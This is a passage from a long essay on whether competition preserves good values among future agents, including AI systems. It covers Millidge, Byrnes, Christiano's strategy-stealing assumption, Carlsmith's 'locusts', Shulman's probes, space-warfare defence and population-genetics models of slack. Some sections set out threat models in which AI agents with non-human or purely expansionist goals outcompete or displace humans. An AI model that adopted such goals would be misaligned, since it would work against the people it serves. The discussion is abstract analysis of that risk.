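Millidge leaves open whether AI systems would meet these conditions. Even among humans, the conditions exclude much that people care about. Cattle can't retaliate, people with advanced dementia can't return a favour, and people born three centuries from now can do neither. Concern for them doesn't arise from dealings between near equals, though many people would count it among the values most worth keeping. One commenter on Millidge's talk asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and called humans' treatment of other species "not encouraging".

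### Friendship for its own sake

The most developed objection came from Steven Byrnes, the commenter who distinguished intrinsic from instrumental friendship. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who explains in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* why he expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless. He thinks Millidge, in talking about stored rules, conflates motives that behave very differently.

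| Why someone acts as a friend | Where the motive comes from | What happens when friendship stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the friend for the friend's own sake | Evolution | The friendship continues |
| Has a habit of friendliness that paid in the past | Learning during life | It ends once the person notices |
| Works out each time that friendliness pays | Fresh calculation | It ends at once |

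Byrnes thinks learned habits are fragile and that revising them takes no great intelligence. As a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped when he grew up and the habit no longer served him. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested another. A person who has walked the same way for decades would adopt a new gait within moments of putting on high heels. If friendliness were a habit like these, people would drop it just as readily.

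Byrnes holds that friendship is real, and worth preserving, only when someone cares about a friend for the friend's own sake. He adds that a sufficiently capable planner would have no use for curiosity, play or anger either. It could work out when to investigate an unfamiliar object or punish a cheat, and do so without feeling anything.

Millidge's theory explains why agents with limited computing power would use rules, but people's deepest attachments don't behave like rules of thumb. Parents go on loving a child who will never be able to do anything for them, and they don't stop when someone explains the evolutionary function of parental love. Evolution made that attachment hard to change by reflection, so it can last for the rest of a parent's life after it has stopped being useful. It may not last in the lineage, because selection can still favour families in which the attachment is weaker.

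Selection might favour genuine attachment over calculation. People need allies most when they have nothing left to offer, and a calculating ally leaves then. So anyone choosing a friend has reason to prefer one who truly cares. If people can tell the difference, those who care will have better friends, and they will benefit from their devotion even though they don't care for the sake of that benefit.

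How well this answers Byrnes depends on whether people can tell real devotion from imitation. If a calculating agent can imitate devotion with little effort, it gets the friends without the burden of loyalty. A very capable agent might instead understand the whole argument, alter its own motives so that it could not desert its friends, and let them inspect the result. It would then be a real friend, though it became one for calculated reasons. That would meet much of Byrnes's objection, but only among agents that can rewrite themselves and prove that they have done so.

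### Other ways to do the same work

Even if affection and curiosity are useful, something quite different might serve the same purpose. One commenter argued that evolution could have produced tool-using social omnivores whose instincts differed from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are for walking, but an engineer who knew only that could infer very little about their shape.

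Another participant agreed that these drives help to stabilise cooperation, but thought Millidge expected too much convergence. For each drive on Millidge's list, this commenter asked whether an AI would need a recognisable version of it to succeed, and each time answered "pretty much no". A further comment described affection as a matter of degree, ranging from an animal that merely associates certain companions with food to one that seeks them out, grooms them, responds to their signals and tries to further their interests within the customs of its group. Selection for cooperation might stop anywhere along that range, and most people would find the simplest form of affection a poor substitute for friendship.

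Values can also resemble human values without being good. Millidge's list includes envy, which would be recognisable even in a society that no one would want to live in.

Cooperation can exclude people as well. The commenter who compared machine societies to a world of corporations could imagine machines with trust, reputations, coalitions and even play, but saw no good reason to expect those coalitions to admit humans or to include any machine that could enjoy them. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) considers a related case, in which many highly intelligent agents of roughly equal ability, drawn at random from all possible designs, compete under Malthusian conditions. It concludes that the winners would probably not support human flourishing, because ruthless strategies would win by default. This conclusion is a judgement, not the output of a model, but it shows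 that equality among the competitors may not help anyone else. The post also says that developers are exploring only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, so the competitors may start out much more alike, and much closer to present-day AI models, than a random draw would suggest.

Humans might be at a particular disadvantage in such a contest. Many keep promises and refuse to steal even when no one would find out. According to one commenter, this works well as long as everyone else is human, but it lets selfish, flexible rivals that reproduce quickly exploit them. Anger at cheats is supposed to protect people from such exploitation, but it evolved to deal with cheats they could recognise, who lived nearby and reproduced no faster than their victims.

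### From origin to persistence

A commenter on Millidge's published talk argued, borrowing Carlsmith's phrase "deep atheism", that no natural force, including slack and competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition "can produce goodness", and had done so in human evolution, but that it doesn't always and that the circumstances matter. He still thought that many kinds of competition might lead to cooperation, though that cooperation need not involve humans or look like what humans call good.

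Millidge (2026) also presents the pessimists' case in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, and says he has made such an argument himself. In this argument, AI systems that spend some of their effort helping humans could lose ground to others that spend all of it on expansion, even if most systems were friendly at the start.

The remaining argument is that because competition produced these values, it will probably maintain them. This assumes that the values will keep the advantage that made them spread. Suppose that music first spread in the valley because families who sang together kept time while reaping and brought in more grain, so that unmusical households raised 1% fewer children. Music would have risen from 1% of households to 99% in 914 generations. Then a pedlar brings a cheap bell that keeps the reapers in time just as well. Singing now takes up hours without adding to the harvest,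 so musical households raise 1% fewer children. After another 914 generations, music is back to 1% of households.

By the day the pedlar arrives, selection has favoured music in the valley for more than nine hundred generations. That record does not predict what happens in the next generation, because selection works against music once the valley has the bell. The reapers still keep time, so the function of singing survives, but the love of singing does not. Millidge's account of what feelings are for therefore gives stronger support to a forecast about functions than to one about feelings.

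A value's history is still some evidence of whether it will last. If selection has long maintained a value, and neither the conditions nor the alternatives have changed, the value will probably persist, so a pessimist has to identify a change in one or the other. Some of Millidge's conditions are also very general. Wherever agents of similar strength meet repeatedly and can remember one another, reciprocity and some way of punishing cheats are likely to be advantageous. This is a fairly good reason to expect reciprocity to persist. The argument is weaker for affection, which has more possible substitutes, and hardly applies to a taste for music.

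The number of past successes is also hard to interpret. Bostrom's warning about planets applies here, because only creatures with values and curiosity would ask whether competition produces those traits. Human evolution proves that competition can produce them, but it doesn't show how often competition among intelligent creatures has that result.

In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson suggests that cultural selection has been weak over the last few centuries, and that people have drifted back from the attitudes of farmers towards those of foragers, which their genes make more natural to them. Wealth, health and peace have left them freer to indulge these preferences. If this conjecture is right, the farmers' values began to fade once the pressure that had maintained them weakened, so having arisen through competition did not make them secure. The forager attitudes, however, outlasted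 thousands of years of farming, because genes change much more slowly than customs. Inherited feelings can persist long after conditions turn against them in a species that takes twenty-five years to produce a generation, but minds that could copy and edit themselves would have far less of that protection.

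## The view that agents with other goals can compete on equal terms

So far the dispute has been about whether values such as loving music or caring about a friend help an agent compete. Some writers think this matters less than it seems to, because a patient agent doesn't need its values to be useful. Someone who wants a world full of music can behave exactly as a pure wealth maximiser would until the contest is over and then spend the winnings on music, so the value neither helps nor hinders them while they compete.

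### Stealing a rival's strategy

This idea is usually called strategy stealing, after an argument in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works without identifying any good moves, because each player can do whatever the other can.

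In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to people competing with AI systems that don't share their goals. A system that aimed only to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, would first seek money, computers and security. People who want happy lives can use the same things, and can presumably get them by the same methods. The assumption is that this holds generally, so agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and have no inherent disadvantage. If so, a group that starts with a tenth of the world's resources can expect to direct about a tenth of the future, whatever its goals.

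In noughts and crosses, the rules guarantee the symmetry. In other settings, someone has to show that it holds. Copying a strategy also requires understanding it. An owner who insists on understanding every step of a plan before approving it can't use a plan that is too subtle for her to understand.

People could have others compete on their behalf. Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they love. The parents don't have to be good at fighting. Carlsmith thinks machines will eventually outdo human workers at almost every job, but he doesn't infer that human values must lose too. AI systems might earn money and win wars for people who couldn't, then hand over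 the proceeds. The endless dull work in Bostrom's scenario could likewise pay for someone else's games and dancing. Carlsmith doubts that labour and values separate this cleanly, because the argument treats a mind's goals as a part that could be removed and fitted to a different worker.

### Two estates

Suppose two families each own an estate worth £1 million, and both estates earn 2% a year after inflation. One family spends 1% of its wealth on concerts every year, while the other reinvests everything. After 500 years, the first family has 0.99^500, or about 0.66%, of the other's wealth. The ratio would be the same at any rate of return, as long as both estates earned it.

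| Share of wealth spent each year | Wealth after 500 years, relative to a family that spends nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 1% | 0.66% |

The concert-givers are not poor. Their estate has grown to about £131 million, but their neighbours have £20 billion.

Now suppose the neighbours love concerts just as much but put them off for 500 years. During that time their wealth keeps pace with that of any family that cares only for money, and at the end they have £20 billion to spend on music. The impatient family spends about £135 million over the same period. Even if it then spends everything it has left, its total spending on music is roughly a seventy-fifth of what the patient family can afford. Someone who wants as much music as possible, and doesn't mind when, would have reason to wait even without any rivals.

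Many values depend on when they are fulfilled. Nobody can postpone comforting a dying father or teaching a child to read, and a concert in the year 2500 does nothing for the people who went without one in 2100. Deferral works best for goals such as the greatest total happiness, for which it doesn't matter in which century the happiness occurs. Competition between patient and impatient agents would therefore still select among values, favouring those whose fulfilment can be delayed.

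Hanson has long argued that patience and competitiveness go together. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that people who care only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and make art, whereas anyone planning for a decade has to earn a living and keep friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year, but its chances over several decades are worse. He concludes that people who care about the distant future should pay more attention to competition than others do, and complains that most of them instead assume someone can control it.

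In *Long Views Are Coming*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually favour organisations that can plan over very long spans, and that these will come to dominate. One possible model is an investment fund free to reinvest all its assets. He would welcome this because the future would no longer be neglected, though he is somewhat uneasy about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people. This supports the claim that patience is an advantage, but the strategy-stealing argument depends on more than that. A patient agent may want happy lives, paperclips or growth for its own sake, and Hanson does not claim that agents with these different goals would do equally well.

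### When the spending can start

The patient family has to stop waiting at some point if anyone is to hear the music. In the estates example there is no natural time to stop, because whoever starts spending begins to fall behind, whether in year 1 or year 501.

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, argued that cosmology sets an end date for the competition. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising the stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts, a name he used thirteen years before Carlsmith's talk, care only about spreading as fast as they can. Both send out self-replicating probes, which already need a vast store of data for navigation and engineering. Instructions to produce happy lives later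 might add a billionth to that store. Because data makes up little of a probe's mass, Shulman guesses that this would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered ten billion light-years, a far smaller delay than bad luck with meteorites could cause either side.

With unlimited room, even a slight speed disadvantage would be fatal to the Eudaimonians. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart and the Locusts are faster by a fraction *ε*. To reach a star *d* light-years beyond the Eudaimonians' home, the Locusts must travel *d* + 10 light-years. If nobody stops them on the way, they still arrive first when *d* is greater than 10/*ε*.

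| The Locusts' advantage in speed | Distance beyond which they arrive first in every direction |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years |

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. An advantage of one part in a trillion is too small to matter in the time available, though an advantage of 1% would determine almost the entire outcome. Once the probes reach the last accessible galaxies, the race ends and the Eudaimonians can start producing the lives they wanted.

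They could begin earlier in places well behind the frontier. Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed that this would work for competitors who first raced as hard as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race, but added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

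To keep pace, the Eudaimonians would still have to burn up an oasis wherever doing so gave a noticeable gain in speed, as in Hanson's negative-sum race for the cosmic commons. They would then get an equal share of whatever was left. Shulman expects plenty to remain, because burning becomes less useful as the reachable universe fills up, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

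But if new rivals keep appearing, the last day never comes, and the patient family always behaves like a family that loves only money. It still loves music in the sense that, unlike its neighbour, it would pay for a concert as soon as this became safe. That difference is real, but it is of no use to anyone who wants the future to contain music, because the family never pays for the concert.

The love might not last, either. While the family never acts on its love of music, selection cannot act against it, but nothing keeps it in place. Children who have never heard a concert may grow up admiring thrift for its own sake. Carlsmith worries about a similar change, in which agents who first wanted power or growth only as means come to love them, and gain an edge by doing so. Shulman thinks machines could resist such changes far better than animals can, because they can compare several copies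 of their instructions and correct any errors. This should preserve the wording of an instruction, but it is less help to a mind that keeps learning and may come to understand the same words differently.

### Costs that cannot wait

Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In many of them, as with the concerts, the agent can't put off the spending without giving up the value.

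Some values can put an agent at a disadvantage while the contest is still going on. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal must keep to those moral constraints throughout, and nothing guarantees that it will win anyway. An agent that cares about frail biological humans must protect them from enemies who can threaten them, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have to do. Preventing value drift also takes resources, which a rival can save if it doesn't care what its successors want.

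An estate whose owners reflect for ten years before investing anything ends up 18% behind a rival earning 2% a year, and stays 18% behind from then on, which is a bearable loss. Delay can be far more damaging in a race for unclaimed territory. If two fleets leave the same planet at the same speed, the one that leaves ten years earlier reaches every star first. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk singled out such a race as a serious danger because it would favour people who hadn't stopped to think. Shulman's probes could avoid some of the delay by carrying an instruction to obey later orders, so that their makers could keep deliberating after the launch. This would not help someone who doubted whether to launch at all.

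People may also be easier to talk into some values than others, in which case a movement can lose its members without losing any resources to a more efficient rival.

Another problem is that the winning strategy may itself be harmful. The most competitive way to run an economy or an army may involve tyranny or a great deal of suffering. A good agent could keep pace by copying it, but would then cause the harm it hoped to prevent. Millidge's evidence that liberal societies outcompeted most others is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith regards a century or so of such evidence as a small sample of the possible political systems.

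A commenter on the 2012 post raised a version of this worry about the probes. If the probes can feel, and each one that runs out of energy suffers something like death by starvation, the suffering might outweigh the happiness at the end. Shulman replied that they would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so the later happy lives would far outnumber the probes. The commenter conceded that they had been somewhat too pessimistic.

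Carlsmith doesn't estimate the size of any of these disadvantages. Over 500 years, a scruple that costs 0.01% of wealth a year reduces final wealth by about 5%, while one that costs 1% a year reduces it by more than 99%. It also matters whether the cost ends. The assumption that agents with other goals can compete on equal terms fits best with the broadly consequentialist outlook it came from, which judges actions by their results and so can treat almost everything before the end as a means. It is unlikely to hold for someone who thinks it matters how one lives along the way.

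### Rivals who enjoy the race

Even an agent with no scruples and no dependants can be at a disadvantage against agents with locust-like values. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to turn it into paperclips eventually, so it is reluctant to burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A locust-like agent isn't reluctant, because it wants to consume the galaxy anyway. In Carlsmith's illustration, burning the galaxy increases speed by 1%, though nobody knows what the real gain would be. That 1% is ten billion times the handicap in Shulman's estimate, which covered the burden of carrying extra instructions but not the speed lost by keeping some of the galaxy.

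An agent with good values could make a deal with a paperclip maximiser, since both would rather not waste galaxies. A locust-like agent doesn't mind the waste, so it would gain nothing from a deal. Setting it an example of restraint wouldn't help either. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a program that always defects, or with a leopard. The good agent and the locusts might still agree on a border if fighting would slow the locusts down, but the locusts would burn everything on their side.

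When a questioner pointed out that several of the listed failures could handicap bad agents as easily as good ones, Carlsmith agreed that his case was "a little cheat-sy". He had been able to choose, from all possible value systems, whichever one would beat the good agent, whereas a real rival might have scruples and dependants of its own. Some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over one's own, but good values only have to withstand the rivals they actually face. He counts this as a reason for hope.

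The hope is weaker if selection produces the locusts, as on Hanson's frontier, because then no one has to design them. An audience member remarked that the first such rivals would be only "half-locusts", and Carlsmith replied that the pressure would still be in the same direction. How far selection shifts values depends on how faithfully agents copy them and how many generations the contest lasts. Patient agents that can check their copies and travel in long hops can copy their values more faithfully, and go through fewer generations, than Hanson's settlers.

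### Whether settled resources are safe

An agent that has stopped growing must be able to keep what it has. If a growing rival can take its galaxy, the agent must keep arming forever, and Carlsmith notes that an arms race would suit locusts. But if holding a settled galaxy takes few resources, the agent can set a little aside for defence and use the rest for its own goals.

One commenter on his talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in most respects at about 80%, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value. The commenter argued that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can hold a place with a small fraction of the resources there. The 20% estimate covers only what attackers might take and leaves out everything that locusts would claim by arriving first.

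Millidge makes a much fuller case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), while warning that he is not a physicist. He considers two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, each with the resources of a whole galaxy. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It will hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but miss anything that has changed course unpredictably. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but defenders who see the launch have more than 250,000 years to prepare and need only deflect it slightly.

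An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that the ships must carry and accelerate their own braking fuel, and that their exhaust would point at the defenders like a beacon for thousands of years.

To stay safe, the defenders scatter into billions of moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than fixed structures around stars. The commenter who gave the 80% figure admitted that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge attacks. Sceptics add that an attacker with far more industry could overwhelm the defences by numbers, and that forecasts based on rockets and lasers may look foolish in a million years.

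There might also be weapons that destroy without conquering. One example is vacuum decay, a conjectured collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The same commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger it, but did not count it against the defenders' advantage because no one would gain resources from it. That is a reasonable way to define the advantage, but an agent that had spent a billion years saving up would still lose everything.

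*Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, takes the opposite view to Millidge's, arguing that mutual deterrence will fail in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the defenders Millidge describes have already spread out. A civilisation confined to one planet, on a predictable orbit, has none of their advantages, and a rival that fears its growth has a strong reason to strike early. So a patient agent may be in most danger near the beginning, when it has the fewest resources. Distance also doesn't protect rivals on the same planet from one another, so whether one can safely stop competing depends on laws, treaties and police.

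### What a world of locusts might be like

Carlsmith is not sure that the result would be worthless if the locusts won, since they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting more intelligent. An audience member suggested that something simple and mindless, like a blight, might spread most efficiently. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought that competition with clever rivals would probably favour intelligence in the end.

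Carlsmith leaves open whether any mind with a working model of itself and the world would be conscious. If so, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is more doubtful that pleasure accompanies getting what one wants. Some people hope that whatever works well will also be beautiful. He is more doubtful about this too, because he finds gazelles beautiful but is less impressed by missiles and factories. Cooperation could survive because it is useful, but nobody would have a reason to be kind to the weak.

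The locusts' world might at least be varied, whereas much of what people dislike about a universe of paperclips is its sameness. Competition need not produce a single winner. Carlsmith observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so different strategies could keep displacing one another, as they do in an ecosystem. Such a world would also contain war. He suggests people might feel about it much as they now feel about wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. He thinks a very bad outcome from unrestrained competition is plausible enough that no one should simply let it run.

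## The view that slack protects values and lets better forms arise

On a fourth view, a patient agent may not have to put off what it values until the competition is over, because real competition is seldom so tight that everyone who spends a little on music is eliminated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named this looseness "slack" in 2017. Its proponents have since made two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that slack protects values that harder competition would remove. The second is that slack lets a lineage reach a better form that it could not reach under full pressure, so competing less hard for a while can be the way to win.

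### Where the idea came from

Mowshowitz defined slack as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior" and was thinking of ordinary life. People with spare time and money can turn down a bad bargain, plan years ahead, stand by a friend or play a game, while people with neither have to do whatever will pay the next bill.

*Another Look at Slack*, a later defence of the definition, explains the word "binding" with the old quip that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law applies to the rich but doesn't bind them, because they have houses. People can gain slack by having a constraint lifted, building up a buffer against it, or finding a way round it. But lifting a constraint can also leave everyone with more freedom and less slack. Suppose the farming valley forbids work after sunset, and the musical households sing in the evenings. If the valley lifts the ban,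 the most ambitious farmers will work by lamplight, and the others will have to join them to keep up.

Hanson described much the same condition eight years before Mowshowitz, without calling it slack. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he argued that people in rich countries act on beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival, to an extent no other era could match. He attributed this partly to wealth, which makes mistakes less harmful. He also blamed the pace of change, which makes it hard to dismiss anything as impossible, and stories and music made by specialists far more skilled than the storytellers and musicians our ancestors heard. His clearest example was that people had fewer children as they grew richer.

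Hanson expects this shelter to be brief. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he recalled placing the present between two much longer periods in which people live near subsistence and behave more adaptively. He added that he had not thought enough about how painful a return to stronger selection might be. He also calls many of the sheltered beliefs delusions, so he is much less inclined than Mowshowitz to see slack as worth protecting.

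In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander took up Mowshowitz's word and made slack the opposite of Moloch, the subject of his essay six years earlier. He uses it for the "total absence of competition", which is not quite what Mowshowitz meant. A millionaire in a cut-throat trade has plenty of room for manoeuvre despite having many competitors, while a hermit on poor land has no competitors but could die after one failed harvest. The claim that slack protects values mostly concerns agents like the millionaire, who can survive small losses. The claim that slack lets better forms arise depends on how strongly the environment selects against a variant that is worse than its rivals.

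### Shelter for costly values

Abundance alone only partly protects a value that reduces fitness, since musical households can multiply in good times while their share of the valley falls. To protect that share, slack has to break the link between a household's surplus and its number of heirs. If custom allows each farm exactly two heirs, a family that spends its surplus on fiddles leaves as many descendants as one that spends it on tools, so music no longer reduces fitness. In rich countries, people's own preferences have much of the same effect. Most couples could raise more children than they do, so the money they spend on concerts rarely reduces the number of grandchildren they have. This protection lasts only while few people use their wealth to raise more children. Hanson points to the Hutterites, a religious community that grows much faster than the population around it.

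Slack also does not determine what people do with it. In *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019), Hanson argues that people who feel safe return to an old human contest for status. He sees the same pattern at Versailles, in the courtly world of the *Tale of Genji* and at Google, where beauty, wit, taste and alliances count for more than practical results. If he is right, people who escape one competition tend to start another. Music and conversation might benefit, since they impress others. Looking after a confused neighbour when no one is watching would benefit less, although people with slack would at least have time for it.

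So the first claim is plausible for people who already have slack, but it doesn't explain why slack should last. The second claim might explain this. If groups that allow their members some slack eventually outperform groups that don't, competition between groups could preserve slack, and values that don't maximise fitness could survive within it. But competition might preserve only as much slack as helps the group compete, just as Alexander's slave owner allows only as much rest as is profitable.

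### The three-part eye

Alexander introduces the second claim with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye would need three parts, which must evolve in order, each through rare mutations. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food and is useless without the other two. An animal with a complete eye would easily beat its blind rivals, but one with only one or two parts is slightly worse off than one with none. The incomplete eyes form a fitness valley, a set of less fit intermediates between a present form and a fitter one.

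Alexander compares evolution to water in a landscape where lower ground stands for higher fitness. Water in a puddle can't reach a deep pit just beyond a small rise, because it can't flow uphill. Likewise, if the less fit animal always died, the first part of an eye would vanish every time it appeared. With no competition at all, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would never spread. He concludes that eyes evolve fastest somewhere between these two extremes.

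Many things could loosen competition enough. A disaster might kill most of the population and leave generations of survivors with more food than they can eat. Dead whales might provide extra food for whichever animals happen to be nearby, or mountains might divide the species into small groups in which chance matters more. Alexander says that eyes on Earth didn't need any of this, because scientists think each step towards them was useful in itself. His imagined planet illustrates how slack could help but gives no evidence of how often it has.

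### How fast a population crosses a valley

Population geneticists have studied this problem mathematically, and their results support a weaker version of Alexander's claim. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, start with a valley that takes two mutations to cross. The first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction *d*. Together, the two mutations produce a form fitter than the original. This form has a probability *p* of surviving its risky first generations and taking over. When its fitness advantage is modest, *p* is about equal to that advantage, so a form that is 10% fitter succeeds about one time in ten.

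In a population of *N*, the first mutation appears *N* × *u*₁ times per generation, where *u*₁ is its rate per individual. Most of the resulting family lines die out almost at once. But a cost of *d* makes little difference to a line while it is small, so a fraction *d* of the lines last for about 1/*d* generations and reach about 1/*d* members. At a cost of 1%, one line in a hundred reaches about a hundred members and lasts about a hundred generations. A lucky line therefore gives the second mutation about 1/*d*² chances to occur. Multiplying the share of lucky lines by these chances, by the second mutation rate *u*₂ and by *p* gives *u*₂ × *p*/*d* for each first mutation, and so:

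rate of crossing ≈ *N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × *p* / *d*

*Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* describes the rate at which new forms replace old ones as the product of the number of less fit mutants, the chance that one of them mutates again, and the chance that the resulting form takes over.

Suppose a population has 100,000 members, each mutation occurs once in a million births, and the finished form is 10% fitter than the original. The fuller equations of Weissman and colleagues give these average waiting times:

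| Cost of the first mutation | Generations until the finished form takes hold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | 500,000 |
| 0.25% | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 110,000 |
| 0.01% | 39,000 |
| None | 34,000 |

In the upper rows, halving the fitness disadvantage *d* doubles the rate, as the short formula predicts. In the lower rows, reducing *d* hardly changes the rate, because the second mutation usually arrives before such a small disadvantage has had time to matter. The short formula works only when *d* is well above 2√(*u*₂ × *p*) (about 0.06% here). The population must also be large enough that the disadvantaged form doesn't take over by chance (well above 700 here), and *N* × *u*₁ must be well below 1 (it is 0.1 here), since otherwise several promising lines may be alive at once.

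These results show that a population need not stay stuck like the trapped water. The less fit intermediate never has to become common, or even last, because its line only needs to produce the second mutation before dying out. In this example, slack can make the crossing about thirty times faster, but the population gets across without it. Even in Alexander's extreme case, where every animal with a partial eye dies without offspring, one animal in a very large number would be born with both mutations at once.

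Slack matters much more in wider valleys. If an eye needs three parts and the two partial stages reduce fitness by 1% and 2%, with the other numbers unchanged, the expected wait is about 20 billion generations. Halving both losses shortens the wait to 5 billion, because the rate now depends on the product of the two. If partial eyes don't reduce fitness at all, the wait falls to roughly half a million. Alexander's choice of three parts is therefore important, because a large population can cross a narrow valley under full pressure, but a wide one may be impassable in practice unless something reduces the fitness losses.

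But easier conditions usually weaken rewards as well as penalties. If good times halved both the disadvantage of the first mutation and the advantage of the finished form, *p*/*d* would stay the same, and in the upper part of the table the crossing would take as long as before. To help, slack has to reduce the penalty for the intermediate form more than it reduces the reward for the finished one. One of Alexander's suggestions, alternating periods of high and low slack, could do this, because partial eyes would accumulate in the easy times and complete ones would spread in the hard times.

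Isolation can speed a crossing without making the first mutation any less harmful. If the same 100,000 animals lived in 1,000 groups of 100 that never met, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% could spread through a whole group by luck, and any newborn in that group could then acquire the second mutation. Weissman and colleagues' formulas for small populations imply that one of the groups would have the two-part form after about 16,000 generations, compared with a million for the undivided population. A single population of about 700 would wait longest, tens of millions of generations, because it is large enough that the first mutation is unlikely to spread to every member by luck, but too small to produce many mutants. The new form could spread beyond its original group only if the groups had some contact.

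These calculations apply to asexual populations with one route across the valley. When animals mate, their offspring can combine mutations from both parents or lose a combination that one parent had. Weissman and colleagues add that biologists know very little about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature. The calculations therefore show that slack sometimes helps a great deal, but not how often evolution has depended on it.

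### Why no one can slacken alone

An animal with a partial eye can't make the rest of its species compete less while its descendants evolve a complete one. Alexander therefore treats slack as a group-selection problem, in which the group would gain if every member competed less, but any member that does so alone loses to the others. He imagines a species that meets a deadly solar flare once in an eon. Animals with a natural shield against flares need 1% more food, so the shield becomes rare long before the next flare, as music does in the valley. The flare then kills almost the whole species.

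A group can escape this trap if its rules bind its members and groups with better rules do better than others, which is a form of multilevel selection. Alexander's model is the body, in which a cell that divides as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbours and eventually kill the animal. Bodies have evolved ways to destroy such cells because animals that lacked these defences left fewer young.

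Alexander's main human example is academic tenure. Suppose a university reviews its researchers every year. After one year, a researcher who follows fashion has five forgettable papers, while one working on a long, original project is halfway through its first stage. The university keeps only the first, so researchers have to avoid long projects. A university can change this by giving permanent posts to researchers who have proved themselves. If tenure leads to better work, that university will become more famous, and others will have a reason to adopt the same rule. He warns that politics and inertia could prevent this.

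One commenter on the essay objected that the history of tenure doesn't fit its account. The first university dates from 1088, and many universities were centuries old when tenure became common in the nineteenth century. Universities without tenure didn't die out and leave only those with it. According to this commenter, teachers won tenure by organising as workers, which looks more like members rebelling against the group's rules than a group designing better ones. Tenure might also help a university by attracting famous people who bring in grants, whether or not it improves their research.

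The dates are less damaging than the rest of this objection, because a rule can spread by imitation among institutions that never close, as norms and business routines do. But imitation favours the rules that produce the best research only if universities copy them for their results. If universities adopted tenure because staff demanded it or because rivals were using it to recruit, its spread is little evidence of whether slack improves research.

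Even a group that benefits from slack has to survive until the benefit arrives. Suppose a village's rule that everyone rests one day a week makes it grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly than a neighbouring village that started out the same size. After fifty years, it is 61% of its neighbour's size. If the rest days then give someone time to invent a plough that lets the village grow 3 percentage points a year faster than its neighbour, it catches up in about seventeen years. But the neighbour might conquer it in year forty, before the plough is invented.

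Alexander makes a similar point about the strategy game *Civilization*. A player who spends the early turns building an economy will later defeat one who spent them training axemen, unless the axemen arrive first. Players separated by an ocean therefore have more slack than close neighbours. Two neighbours can create some by signing a peace treaty, and they have good reason to do so if they know that rivals overseas are building in peace. But each will be tempted to attack once the other has disarmed.

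The village's neighbour might also copy the plough. The better form would then spread without the rule that made it possible. Alexander tentatively describes something similar in the car industry. In his account, Japan's tariffs protected Toyota while it developed a new way of making cars, American buyers came to prefer the results, and American firms eventually adopted many of the methods. They could do so without adopting the tariffs. Where rivals can easily copy an invention, the group that granted the slack gets only part of the benefit, so selection for granting slack is weaker.

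People can also supply slack through foresight, which evolution lacks. An inventor who needs ten years and $10 million to develop fusion power can raise the money by promising investors a share of the profits. Natural selection can't favour a third of an eye for the advantage a whole eye would later bring. Finance lets people get through unprofitable early stages that would stop blind selection, provided that someone can recognise which projects deserve the money.

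### Finding the direction

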